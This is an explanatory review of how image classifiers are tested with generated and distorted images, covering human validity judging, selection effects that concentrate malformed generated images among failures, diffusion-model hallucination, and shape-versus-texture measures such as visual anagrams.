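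For each image, the team chose a wrong class at random and used the classifier's gradients to find changes that would produce that answer. They limited the total size of the changes to 1 at first, then raised the limit by 3% plus 0.1 after every step, so the search would tend to find a small change before a large one. In one case, the classifier's answer changed from "volcano" to "goldfish" after the search darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground.

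Five judges then voted on whether each image showed the intended class, something else, something unclear or nothing meaningful, and the majority decided. They judged the original image before considering any change to it. There were 16 conditions, one for each combination of four classifiers and four choices of layers. On average, the judges saw 192 originals per condition and rejected 53 of them (28%).

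The team had already dropped every image that the classifier didn't assign to the intended class, so the classifier's answer matched the generator's label on all 53 of those images. Without judges, the images would have looked like sound starting points, and any change in the classifier's answer would have counted as a failure, even though most of the judges didn't think the original image showed the intended class.

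The search made each of the four classifiers give the chosen wrong answer on over 80% of the images. The table shows the average size of change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Numbers can be compared only within a column. Adversarial training means training a network on images with pixel changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them.

| Classifier | First six layers (large features) | Last six layers (fine detail) |
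| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, version 1 | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, version 2 | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool with fine detail but much easier to fool with large features. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks learn to ignore texture and so rely more on shape and colour, including ones that only happen to go with a class. Tests that only change pixels slightly would not have revealed this weakness.

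Dunn and colleagues argue that test images don't need to be photorealistic, only unambiguously of one class, because people want to trust a classifier on any such image. This is their answer to the objection that BigGAN's images often look artificial, so failing on them hardly matters. If judges still see a Pomeranian despite some odd fur, the label "red king crab" is wrong, as it would be for a Pomeranian in a painting. The label is wrong even if the generated image is off-distribution, which may well be the case and would help to explain the mistake.

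This argument seems right about what counts as a mistake, but it doesn't settle how much the mistake matters. Dunn and colleagues wanted to find changes that a classifier might plausibly encounter in use, and an image can be clear even if no camera would ever record it. Someone choosing a classifier for a factory could accept that all these mistakes are real and still reasonably care more about errors on photographs of the factory.

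The argument also applies only to unambiguous images, and a majority vote among five judges is a loose test of ambiguity. If three judges see a dog and the other two see a fox, the split is 60/40, which Weiss and colleagues would accept as ambiguous. An altered image could pass with only two votes, because only the judges who had accepted the original voted on the altered version, and there could be as few as three of them.

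The verdicts were not very stable either. For version 2 of the adversarially trained network, the judges rejected 69 of 164 originals in the experiment on the first six layers, but 43 of 166 in the experiment on the middle six. The originals should have been nearly the same in both, so most of this difference probably comes from the judging. The contest's unanimity rule would have excluded images on which the judges disagreed, but it would also have left fewer images to test.

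### Letting another network check the images

Judging thousands of images by hand is expensive, and some later methods use a second neural network, usually CLIP, for the check. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called codes, and gives a picture of a cat a code similar to that of the words "a cat". *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) presents RiskyDiff, a method that uses CLIP. A "risky" sample is an image that the classifier gets wrong, and "conformity" is the paper's term for label preservation.

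RiskyDiff gives a diffusion model the CLIP code of the class name along with an image code typical of that class. It draws the image code at random from a normal distribution fitted to the codes of real photographs, and keeps it only if a small network predicts that the classifier would fail on such an image. At each denoising step, it then pushes the image in the direction that increases

$$S = \ell(f(\hat{x}), y) + \lambda\, h(\hat{x}) \cdot t_y$$

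Here $\hat{x}$ is an estimate of the finished image, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the intended class, and $\ell$ is a loss that rises as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The first term makes the classifier fail. The second term, the conformity score, compares the image's CLIP code $h(\hat{x})$ with the class name's code $t_y$ and is supposed to keep the image in the intended class.

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If the codes have length 1, as is common with CLIP, the second term can't exceed 0.0001, while a typical classification loss is 0.69 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one half. The conformity score would then have almost no effect, and the image would stay in its class almost entirely because of the class name and image code. The formula doesn't specify the length of the codes, though, and longer codes would give the score more influence.

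Yu and colleagues generated 20 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested four classifiers. Error rates were between 68% and 72%, compared with 51% to 69% for AdvDiffuser and 11% to 23% for AdvDiff, two earlier methods. Images made to fool ResNet-50 also produced error rates of 39% to 43% on three other networks. The networks might share a weakness, but this would also happen if the images no longer showed the intended class.

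The main paper reports no panel of judges, but it gives two pieces of evidence for conformity. The first is a set of example pictures, in which RiskyDiff's cats look like cats while one of AdvDiffuser's looks more like a tiger. The second is that retraining a classifier on the generated images improved it, whereas it should have got worse if many of them had the wrong label. Adding RiskyDiff's images to the training data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, from 78.4% to 79.7%. Ordinary images from the same diffusion model, made without trying to fool a classifier, raised it to 79.4%, so this gain is weak evidence about the risky images in particular. Yu and colleagues got more convincing results from a harder test, in which they trained ResNet-50 on art and tested it on photographs, cartoons and sketches. RiskyDiff's images raised accuracy from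 77.7% to 81.4%, whereas the ordinary generated images lowered it to 74.4%.

Retraining therefore gives some reason to think the labels are good enough to learn from. It can't show which of the classifier's errors were mistakes, because a network can learn even when many of the labels are wrong. If, for example, 28% of the ImageNet pictures didn't show their class, the same share that the judges rejected for BigGAN, ResNet-50's overall error rate of 71.5% could mean an error rate of anywhere from 60% to 99% on the clear pictures, depending on how many of its errors were on the others.

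The method may even favour unclear pictures. The small network that selects image codes was trained on real photographs that the classifier got wrong, some of which were probably ambiguous or mislabelled. Because the network chooses codes that resemble those of the misclassified photographs, the generated images could also be ambiguous or mislabelled.

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues searched for text prompts that lead to failures. They asked only whether an image contained a dog, which, like the choice between a bird and a bicycle, is usually easy for people. Their classifier, a Vision Transformer, answered this question correctly for more than 99% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Each prompt combined a viewpoint, a colour, a place, a time of day and the weather, which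 gave 1,032 sensible combinations.

The team used Stable Diffusion to make 50 usable images for every combination, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. The classifier found the dog in 98% of the images of a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach, and in 66% of the images of a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night.

Bayesian optimisation can find the worst combinations without testing them all. It fits a simple statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the classifier's accuracy on the untested combinations. It then tests the combination that looks most likely to give a lower accuracy than any found so far, updates the model and repeats. Le Coz and colleagues write that this found all of the worst 10% after testing about 40% of the combinations, although one of their captions gives about 300 combinations, which would be 29%. Choosing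 combinations at random would mean testing nearly all of them to find the same 10%.

Le Coz and colleagues also filtered these images with CLIP, keeping an image only if it matched its own prompt more closely than any of the other 1,031. Since every prompt describes a dog, this check can tell a foggy mountain from a sunny beach, but it never compares "a dog" with "no dog". A picture without a recognisable dog could therefore pass if its colours and background fitted the prompt. The team report no human judges. They note that some images clearly show dogs that the classifier missed, which are mistakes on anyone's view, but they also found that nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons. A search for low accuracy will find combinations that the generator draws badly as readily as ones that the classifier handles badly, so the combinations with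 the lowest accuracy most need a human check.

### Images with poor evidence

Counting only clear images is fair to the classifiers, but even with careful judges it leaves out images with poor evidence, where safety often matters most. The contest excluded any bird or bicycle that was partly hidden or ran past the edge of the picture. Brown and colleagues themselves give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is confident that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. If a parked van hid half of that person, an equivalent rule would exclude the picture, even if every judge could see that it showed a person.

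Another difficulty is that a right answer can come from something other than people's agreement. Agreement may be the only basis for labeling a generated image, but a biopsy may later establish which condition a patient had, even if doctors disagreed about the scan. A classifier can therefore be wrong about real images that this view would leave out.

The usual reply is that a classifier doesn't have to be right about a half-hidden person or a doubtful scan if it abstains and leaves the decision to somebody else. Classifiers should behave this way, but a test restricted to clear images can't show whether they do. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 9,000 are clear and 1,000 could equally well show either of two conditions. Classifier A is wrong about 1% of the clear scans and abstains on the rest. Classifier B is wrong about 0.5% of the clear scans but confidently guesses on the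 rest. B would look better on a test of the clear scans, with 45 mistakes to A's 90. Across all 10,000 scans, though, B would give about 545 wrong answers, because about half of its guesses would be wrong, while A would still give 90.

Abstaining also has drawbacks that the contest's rules don't account for. A hospital can ask a doctor to look at 1,000 scans, but a car approaching a half-hidden figure has to brake or keep going, and one that braked at every doubtful shape would be of little use. How often a classifier should abstain depends on what happens when it does, so a fixed allowance of 20% on ordinary photographs can't suit every use.

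Testing whether a classifier abstains when it should does require images with poor evidence, but it requires less information from the judges than the hubris measure would. It may be enough to establish that informed people disagree about an image, whereas calling a score of 0.98 too high requires an estimate of how their answers would split.

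## The case that many failures come from the image generator

A third view is that many failures in these tests are failures of the image generator. Generators sometimes produce malformed pictures, such as an animal with no recognisable head, and sometimes draw something other than what the tester asked for, so the image is clear but its label is wrong. Even their good pictures may be off-distribution, because they differ from photographs in ways that people rarely notice. Even if bad images are rare in a generator's output, they will be much more common among the images that a classifier gets wrong.

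### How selection concentrates bad images

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images of ducks, and 2% of them don't show a recognisable duck. The classifier gives a label other than "duck" to half of these 200 bad images and to 1% of the 9,800 clear ones. That makes 100 failures on bad images and 98 on clear ones. Just over half of the 198 failures are therefore not the classifier's mistakes, even though 98% of the images were clear.

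A better classifier might be wrong about only 0.1% of the clear images. It would make about 10 real mistakes but could still fail on 100 bad images, which would then make up about 91% of its failures. In general, the share of failures that are on bad images is

$$\frac{b\,e_b}{b\,e_b + (1-b)\,e_c}$$

where $b$ is the share of all images that are bad, $e_b$ is the classifier's failure rate on those and $e_c$ is its failure rate on clear images. As $e_c$ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, however few bad images there are.

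This also distorts comparisons between classifiers. The better classifier makes a tenth as many real mistakes as the weaker one, but it still has about 110 failures compared with 198, and no further improvement on clear images could bring its count below 100. Asking people to check the failures helps, but a better classifier needs a more careful check. If judges wrongly accepted 10 of the 100 bad images, those 10 would be 9% of the weaker classifier's remaining failures and half of the better one's.

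Many of the methods described so far keep altering an image until the classifier's answer changes. A weak classifier's answer may change while the picture is still clear, but a strong classifier requires larger alterations, and its answer may change only once the picture no longer shows the original class. Consistent with this, Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite their earlier finding that inputs that made a high-quality system fail were more likely to be invalid than inputs that made a low-quality one fail. Similarly, in the GASTeN experiments, the more accurate classifier's boundary images were less realistic.

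### What judges saw in the failures

The main study by Riccio and Tonella measured how many failures were real mistakes for each of five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore adds visible patches or changes the brightness, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. SINVAD and Dunn and colleagues' Feature Perturbations use generative networks. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that control its curves.

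Each generator made 100 images from handwritten 5s like those in MNIST, and 100 from 5s like those in SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also made 20 images of pizza to test an ImageNet classifier. The classifiers did not label any of the digit images as 5 or any of the pizza images as pizza. The study used 220 online judges, two for each image. For digits, they could choose any digit from 0 to 9 or say that the picture didn't show one. For pizza, the choices were pizza, the classifier's answer, another real object, or no real object.

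In the table, "valid" is the share of images that both judges assigned to some digit, excluding images whose validity they disagreed on. "Still a 5" is the share of valid images that kept their label. "Confirmed" is a rough estimate, calculated from the published figures, of how many of the 100 failures were real mistakes according to both judges. It may be slightly too high, because the label percentages may leave out other disagreements.

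| Generator | Handwritten: valid / still a 5 | Confirmed | House numbers: valid / still a 5 | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 69 | 77% / 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 98 | 96% / 50% | 35 |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 56 | 90% / 9% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 50 | 81% / 46% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 89 | 61% / 9% | 4 |

About 72% of the failures on handwritten digits were confirmed mistakes, compared with 23% of those on house numbers. The most common problem was a changed label, not a malformed picture. SINVAD's house numbers mostly looked like real house numbers, but few were still 5s. The judges read one as a 1. If the classifier also answered "1", the test would record a correct answer as a failure.

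The generator probably didn't cause all of this. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, so it seems unlikely to have turned half of its 5s into other digits. House number pictures are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, and the two judges agreed about validity on only 68% to 76% of them, compared with 93% to 99% of the handwritten digits. Real house numbers would probably have caused some of the same confusion.

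The pizza results were better, with both judges accepting all 20 images from Feature Perturbations as pizza. Pizza may be easy to draw, since Dunn and colleagues' judges rejected many of BigGAN's pictures of other things. Twenty pizza images are also little evidence about the other 999 classes. With SINVAD, the judges agreed about validity on only 10 of the 20 images and called 4 of those invalid.

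### Automatic checks of validity

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that could replace the judges, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder copies familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the programs reject an image when its copy is poor. They differ mainly in how they set the threshold for a poor copy. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the training images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle needs only the training images and sets its threshold by how many of them the tester is willing to reject by mistake.

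A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than DAIV or SelfOracle did. In the pooled published counts, the judges agreed with each other on 914 images and called 819 of them valid. Accepting every image would have matched their judgment on 90% of these, compared with 70% for DAIV and 81% for SelfOracle. The paper nevertheless describes the programs' agreement with people, 78% on average, as good.

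Of the 95 invalid images, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 of SelfOracle's and 30 of DAIV's were among DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black and white and look nothing like the training photographs. The programs rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including 46 that people could read. Neither program rejected any of the 25 invalid handwritten digits and pizzas.

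These programs detect images that differ from the training data rather than invalid ones. DAIV rejected 59 readable handwritten digits from DLFuzz because their backgrounds were not quite black. Both programs accepted pictures from SINVAD that were made of familiar textures but showed no real object. Neither program checks the label, so both accept an image labelled 5 that has become a perfect 1.

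### A comparison of newer generators

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues relied on human judges for these reasons in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same genetic search for all three. They began with 100 generated or copied images per task and discarded those the classifier got wrong. The search then altered the latent codes of the rest until the classifier's answer changed, for up to 250 rounds. Each failure went to two of the 364 judges, who could mark the image as invalid.

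The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell contains the number of failures, the number that both judges called valid, and the number that also kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
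| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The search changed the classifier's answer for all but 4 of 1,108 starting images. Because the search succeeded so often on every task, the number of failures is almost useless for judging how good each classifier is. Of the 1,104 failures, judges confirmed 687 (62%) as valid and 363 (33%) as real mistakes. Images on which the judges disagreed count as unconfirmed here, so the validity figures are not comparable with the percentages from Riccio and Tonella. Some of those images may have been ambiguous rather than bad, but two judges can hardly establish that.

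For the diffusion model, the share of confirmed mistakes ranged from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. It was low for both digit tasks, where the classifiers were over 95% accurate, and high for ImageNet, where the classifier was 75% accurate. This fits the selection effect, but the GAN's results don't follow this pattern, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion had to adapt from colour pictures to tiny grey digits. A proper test would use one generator and one task with classifiers of different quality.

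Most of the generated failures for pizzas were real, which also counts against any claim that such failures are mostly worthless, at least with a suitable generator and an easily recognised object. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that the larger step size made images less valid. But they exaggerate the diffusion model's advantage on CIFAR-10, writing that it kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN. Their counts are 37 images for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a difference of 32 but a ratio of about 7.

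### How diffusion models make things that were never in the training data

A generator trained only on ordinary pictures can still produce an impossible one. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) attributes this, in diffusion models, to mode interpolation. A mode is a region where training examples cluster, and a model interpolates when it produces something between two nearby modes, where there were no training examples.

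Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. The training numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value of 1.5 was ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster center and essentially never occurred. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 such numbers and drew 100 million from it, some of which fell between the clusters.

The cause lies in the gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points towards more probable numbers. Near a cluster with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(\mu - x)/\sigma^2$. It jumps from about $-0.5/0.0025 = -200$ just below 1.5, where the nearest centre is 1, to about $+200$ just above 1.5, where the nearest centre is 2. A neural network has trouble learning such a sudden jump and learns a gradual slope instead, so a number near 1.5 gets too weak a push towards either centre and can end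 up stuck between them.

When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true gradient, no numbers landed between the clusters. This is strong evidence for the explanation in this simple case. Interpolation also became rarer with more training data and with more distance between clusters. In two dimensions, it happened only between nearest neighbours.

They then trained a model on small images in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared with a probability of one half, and never more than once. About 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape. The team suggest that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation, where a plot shows images with two squares lying between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. A blend of pixels can't explain the error, because both squares are complete. A model trained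 on 5,000 photographs of hands also produced hands with extra or missing fingers. They present mode interpolation only as a possible explanation for the same errors in large text-to-image models.

If the explanation also applies to large models, one could produce an animal between a duck and a rabbit without being asked to. That animal might be ambiguous or invalid. But an impossible image can still be clear, since a hand with six fingers is obviously a hand.

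Aithal and colleagues also proposed a filter. It uses the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image at each step of noise removal. These predictions kept changing for the impossible images and settled for the others. Rejecting images with unstable predictions removed 95% of the impossible shape images and kept 95% of the rest. For hands, the figures were 80% and 81%. A filter with the rates for hands would not remove the selection effect. In the duck illustration, it would leave 40 of the 200 bad images, and the better classifier would still fail on about 20 bad images and 8 clear ones.

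The filter performed much worse in later tests. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, used it to discard 10% of images. This reduced the number of impossible images by 18% for the same kind of shape images and by 9% for hands. Discarding 10% at random would be expected to reduce the number by 10%. The researchers generated images in 25 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original shape experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

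At each step of generation, their own method uses a classifier to find the most likely class for the unfinished image and steers the image towards that class, even if a different class was most likely a step earlier. This reduced impossible images by 73% for the shapes and by 45% for hands. They point out that not all interpolation is bad, since a skin tone between two in the training data is realistic, while a finger position between two may not be. A tester who wants duck-rabbits also needs some interpolation, and this method, like other kinds of guidance, would tend to remove it.

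### Measured differences between generated and real images

Even a well-formed generated image may differ from a photograph. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, a 2025 conference paper by You, Zhang and colleagues, describes networks trained to identify where an image came from. A ResNet-50 distinguished between ImageNet photographs and the output of two diffusion models with 99.87% accuracy. Another network distinguished photographs from the output of three text-to-image models with 93% accuracy, after training on 10,000 examples of each. The differences were mostly in fine detail.

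Unlike object classifiers, though, these detectors were trained to find such differences, and they might rely on a faint pattern that doesn't affect whether a classifier labels an image "duck". The result shows that generated images are measurably off-distribution, but not that this causes any particular failure.

Newer generators don't necessarily solve the problem. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model made pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, and classifiers trained on those pictures were tested on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models tended to be less accurate, even though those pictures look better and match the prompts more closely. The newer pictures had less realistic textures and were less varied.

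Part of the loss of detail comes from the autoencoder that many diffusion models use to compress images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three such autoencoders and trained classifiers on the copies. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73% to about 70%. For classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 52% to under 38%. Passing a real photograph of a duck through the autoencoder can therefore make it somewhat unlike the photographs a classifier was trained on.

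One result from the same study weakens the case that generators are to blame. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised generated pictures more easily the newer the pictures were. The collection as a whole had drifted from real data, but the individual pictures had become more typical of their classes. If a good classifier fails on an ordinary duck from a recent generator, unfamiliar texture alone is a less convincing explanation than it would have been in 2022. The study used prompts for ordinary objects, so this may not hold for hybrids.

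### Unfamiliar images that people recognise

The main reply to this view is that an unfamiliar picture is still a fair test if people recognise what it shows, as Dunn and colleagues argued for BigGAN's artificial-looking images. This is a good defence of off-distribution images, and recent evidence suggests that the best classifiers often cope with them.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAION-C* with distorted photographs rather than generated images. Older tests added blur or noise, but modern models train on huge web collections that already contain blurred and noisy pictures. The team therefore invented six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with hundreds of geometric shapes. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs.

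They tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy averaged over all types and strengths of distortion.

| Observer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best model (a version of EVA) | 67.5% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
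| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |

The best model's lead came largely from pictures that were partly covered or had uneven brightness. With geometric shapes, it scored 81%, compared with 40% for the best person. On mosaics, the best person did better than any listed model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

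The gap between ResNet-50 and EVA suggests that unfamiliarity explains more of the errors in older tests than in newer ones. Most of the classifiers in the generator studies were small or old networks trained on a single dataset. A current model might not make the same mistakes on clear but unfamiliar pictures.

LAION-C doesn't fully meet the reply's condition, because the average person got more than half of the pictures wrong. On the strict view that only clear images count, many of them would be excluded. They still have a right answer, because each one, unlike a generated picture, began as a photograph with a known label.

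A further experiment shows that many of one large Vision Transformer's errors were due to unfamiliarity with the distortions rather than to missing information. Li and colleagues trained the model further on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on photographs redrawn as vertical lines, and from 25% to 67% on those covered with small patches of other pictures. The team think that the retrained network probably used cues that people don't, and that some of the best models recognised heavily covered objects from what remained of the background.

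Making a classifier more robust doesn't fix a malformed picture or a wrong label. If judges read a supposed 5 as a 1, "5" is the wrong answer however robust the classifier is. A generated duck-rabbit is a harder case because it may be both unfamiliar and ambiguous. If a classifier labels it a teapot, the cause could be the mixture of features or the artificial texture. To find out which, researchers would at least need to test the classifier on an equally artificial picture of an ordinary duck.

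## What hybrid, blended and occluded objects each show about a classifier

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a duck or a rabbit. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of duck are

$$\frac{P(\text{duck} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{rabbit} \mid \text{picture})} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{bill}} \times L_{\text{ears}}$$

The prior odds are how common ducks are compared with rabbits before anyone looks at the picture. Each likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more often the feature occurs on ducks than on rabbits. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features vary independently within each class.

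Suppose the prior odds are even, a bill favours duck by 20 to 1, and ears favour rabbit by 20 to 1. A hybrid with both features has duck-to-rabbit odds of $1 \times 20 \times 1/20 = 1$. A blended animal, whose mouth and ears are halfway between a duck's and a rabbit's, has odds of $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$. An animal with its head behind a fence shows neither feature, so its odds stay at the prior value of 1.

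An ideal classifier would give "duck" a score of 0.5 each time. But the hybrid contains strong evidence for both classes, the blend contains evidence for neither, and the occluded picture contains no evidence at all. A fault in the classifier therefore affects them differently, as these illustrative duck scores show:

| Classifier | Hybrid | Blend | Occluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
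| Ignores ears | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counts each halfway feature as 2 to 1 for duck | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Uses prior odds of 3 to 1 for duck | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A single picture isn't enough to identify the fault. A score of 0.75 on the hybrid could come from prior odds of 3 to 1, or from treating the bill as 60 to 1 evidence instead of 20 to 1. Only the wrong prior would also change the scores for the blend and the occluded animal.

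The calculation also assumes that the animal must be a duck or a rabbit. Real animals almost never have both a bill and rabbit's ears, so the hybrid may be more likely to be a composite made by an image generator than to be either animal. A classifier without a "none" class cannot label it as neither.

### Hybrids and the features a classifier relies on

A tester can measure how much a feature matters to a classifier by covering it. Suppose the classifier's odds are 20 to 1 for duck over rabbit with the ears covered. If the odds are 1 to 1 with the ears showing, the ears shift the odds toward rabbit by a factor of 20. If the odds stay at 20 to 1, the ears make no difference. The result is easier to interpret if the tester controls exactly which features conflict, and there are now several ways to do this with diffusion models.

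One way is to separate coarse features from fine ones. Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, made pictures that show one object from far away and another from close up. At each step, they had a diffusion model make two estimates of the noise instead of one, $\epsilon_A$ for the object visible from a distance and $\epsilon_B$ for the object visible up close, and combined them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = G_\sigma(\epsilon_A) + \left[\epsilon_B - G_\sigma(\epsilon_B)\right]$$

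Here $G_\sigma$ is a blur of strength $\sigma$. The first term keeps only the coarse part of one estimate, and the bracket keeps only the fine detail of the other. Because each step is a weighted sum of the noisy image and the noise estimate, the coarse part of the estimate changes only the coarse part of the picture. A weaker blur makes the object seen from a distance more prominent. The method also works with other splits, such as brightness and colour, which gives a picture that changes when someone views it in grey.

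Geng and colleagues made these pictures as illusions, but they would also be useful for testing classifiers. The right answer for such a picture depends on the viewing distance, and shrinking the picture removes fine detail much as stepping back does. A classifier's answer could therefore reasonably change as the picture shrinks, provided that people's answers change at about the same size. If the classifier still answered according to the fine detail after people could no longer see it, that would show a difference from human vision.

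Another way is to keep the parts and change their arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams*, Geng, Park and Owens made pictures that show a different object after someone turns them upside down, flips them or rearranges their pieces. The model estimates the noise once for the picture as it is and once for the rearranged picture, using a different text prompt each time. The method undoes the rearrangement in the second estimate, then averages the two:

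$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon(x, \text{text}_1) + v^{-1}\big(\epsilon(v(x), \text{text}_2)\big)\right]$$

where $v$ is the rearrangement and $v^{-1}$ reverses it. This only works if $v$ leaves the statistics of the noise unchanged. Moving pixels around does, since random noise is still random noise in a new order. Blurring doesn't. Replacing each pixel with the average of four would cut the variance of independent noise to a quarter, and the model has never learned to handle such noise at that step. *Factorized Diffusion* avoids this problem by splitting the noise estimate and leaving the noisy picture alone.

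### Shape against texture

The best-known tests of conflicting features, which are older than these methods, use pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard set in 2018. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people choose the shape in this set about 95% of the time, while a ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

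These pictures are built as hybrids, but they are clear because people agree on what they show. Nearly everyone sees a cat with strange skin, so "elephant" is a mistake even on the view that only clear images should count. A classifier could reasonably give "cat" a high score and "elephant" a small one.

Newer classifiers don't all favour texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that conventional convolutional networks lean towards texture and generative models lean much more towards shape, although the results vary a lot from object to object. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks relied mostly on texture when tested on a modified set of small photographs, while networks also trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

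The usual measure of this preference is called shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Shape bias ignores answers that match neither, which can make a classifier look better as it gets worse. Suppose a classifier gives the shape for 30 of 100 pictures, the texture for 60 and something else for 10. Its shape bias is 33%. If retraining damages its ability to recognise texture, so that it still gives the shape for 30 but the texture for only 10 and something else for 60, its shape bias rises to 75%.

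*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows cue-conflict pictures in which the supposed texture includes recognisable outlines of the object it came from. A classifier that chooses the "texture" class for such a picture may be responding to shape.

Another problem is that the conflicting texture in the standard pictures covers the whole image, not just the object. When Doshi and colleagues used a version without that texture in the background, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, even though the objects' shapes were the same. For ordinary networks, this change raised shape bias about as much as training on pictures with altered textures did.

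### Measuring shape with visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues therefore built a test that a network can't pass using texture alone. They used the anagram method to make 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network passes a pair only if it identifies both animals, and its configural shape score is the share of pairs it passes. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give the same answer for both pictures and never pass. Random guessing would pass one pair in 81.

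For a human baseline, people saw each picture for three quarters of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. The highest-scoring networks came close to the human score. The table gives some of the results, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy where Doshi and colleagues report it.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
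| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained to match images with text | not stated | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled images | not stated | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33, which sees only patches of up to 33 pixels | 61.3% | 5.5% |

SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on photographs, but SigLIP passed 56 pairs and the ViT-B/16 passed 17. A network passes a pair only if it recognises both animals, so the ViT-B/16 may have recognised more than a quarter of the animals. If it recognised one animal in each remaining pair, it classified about 62% of the pictures correctly.

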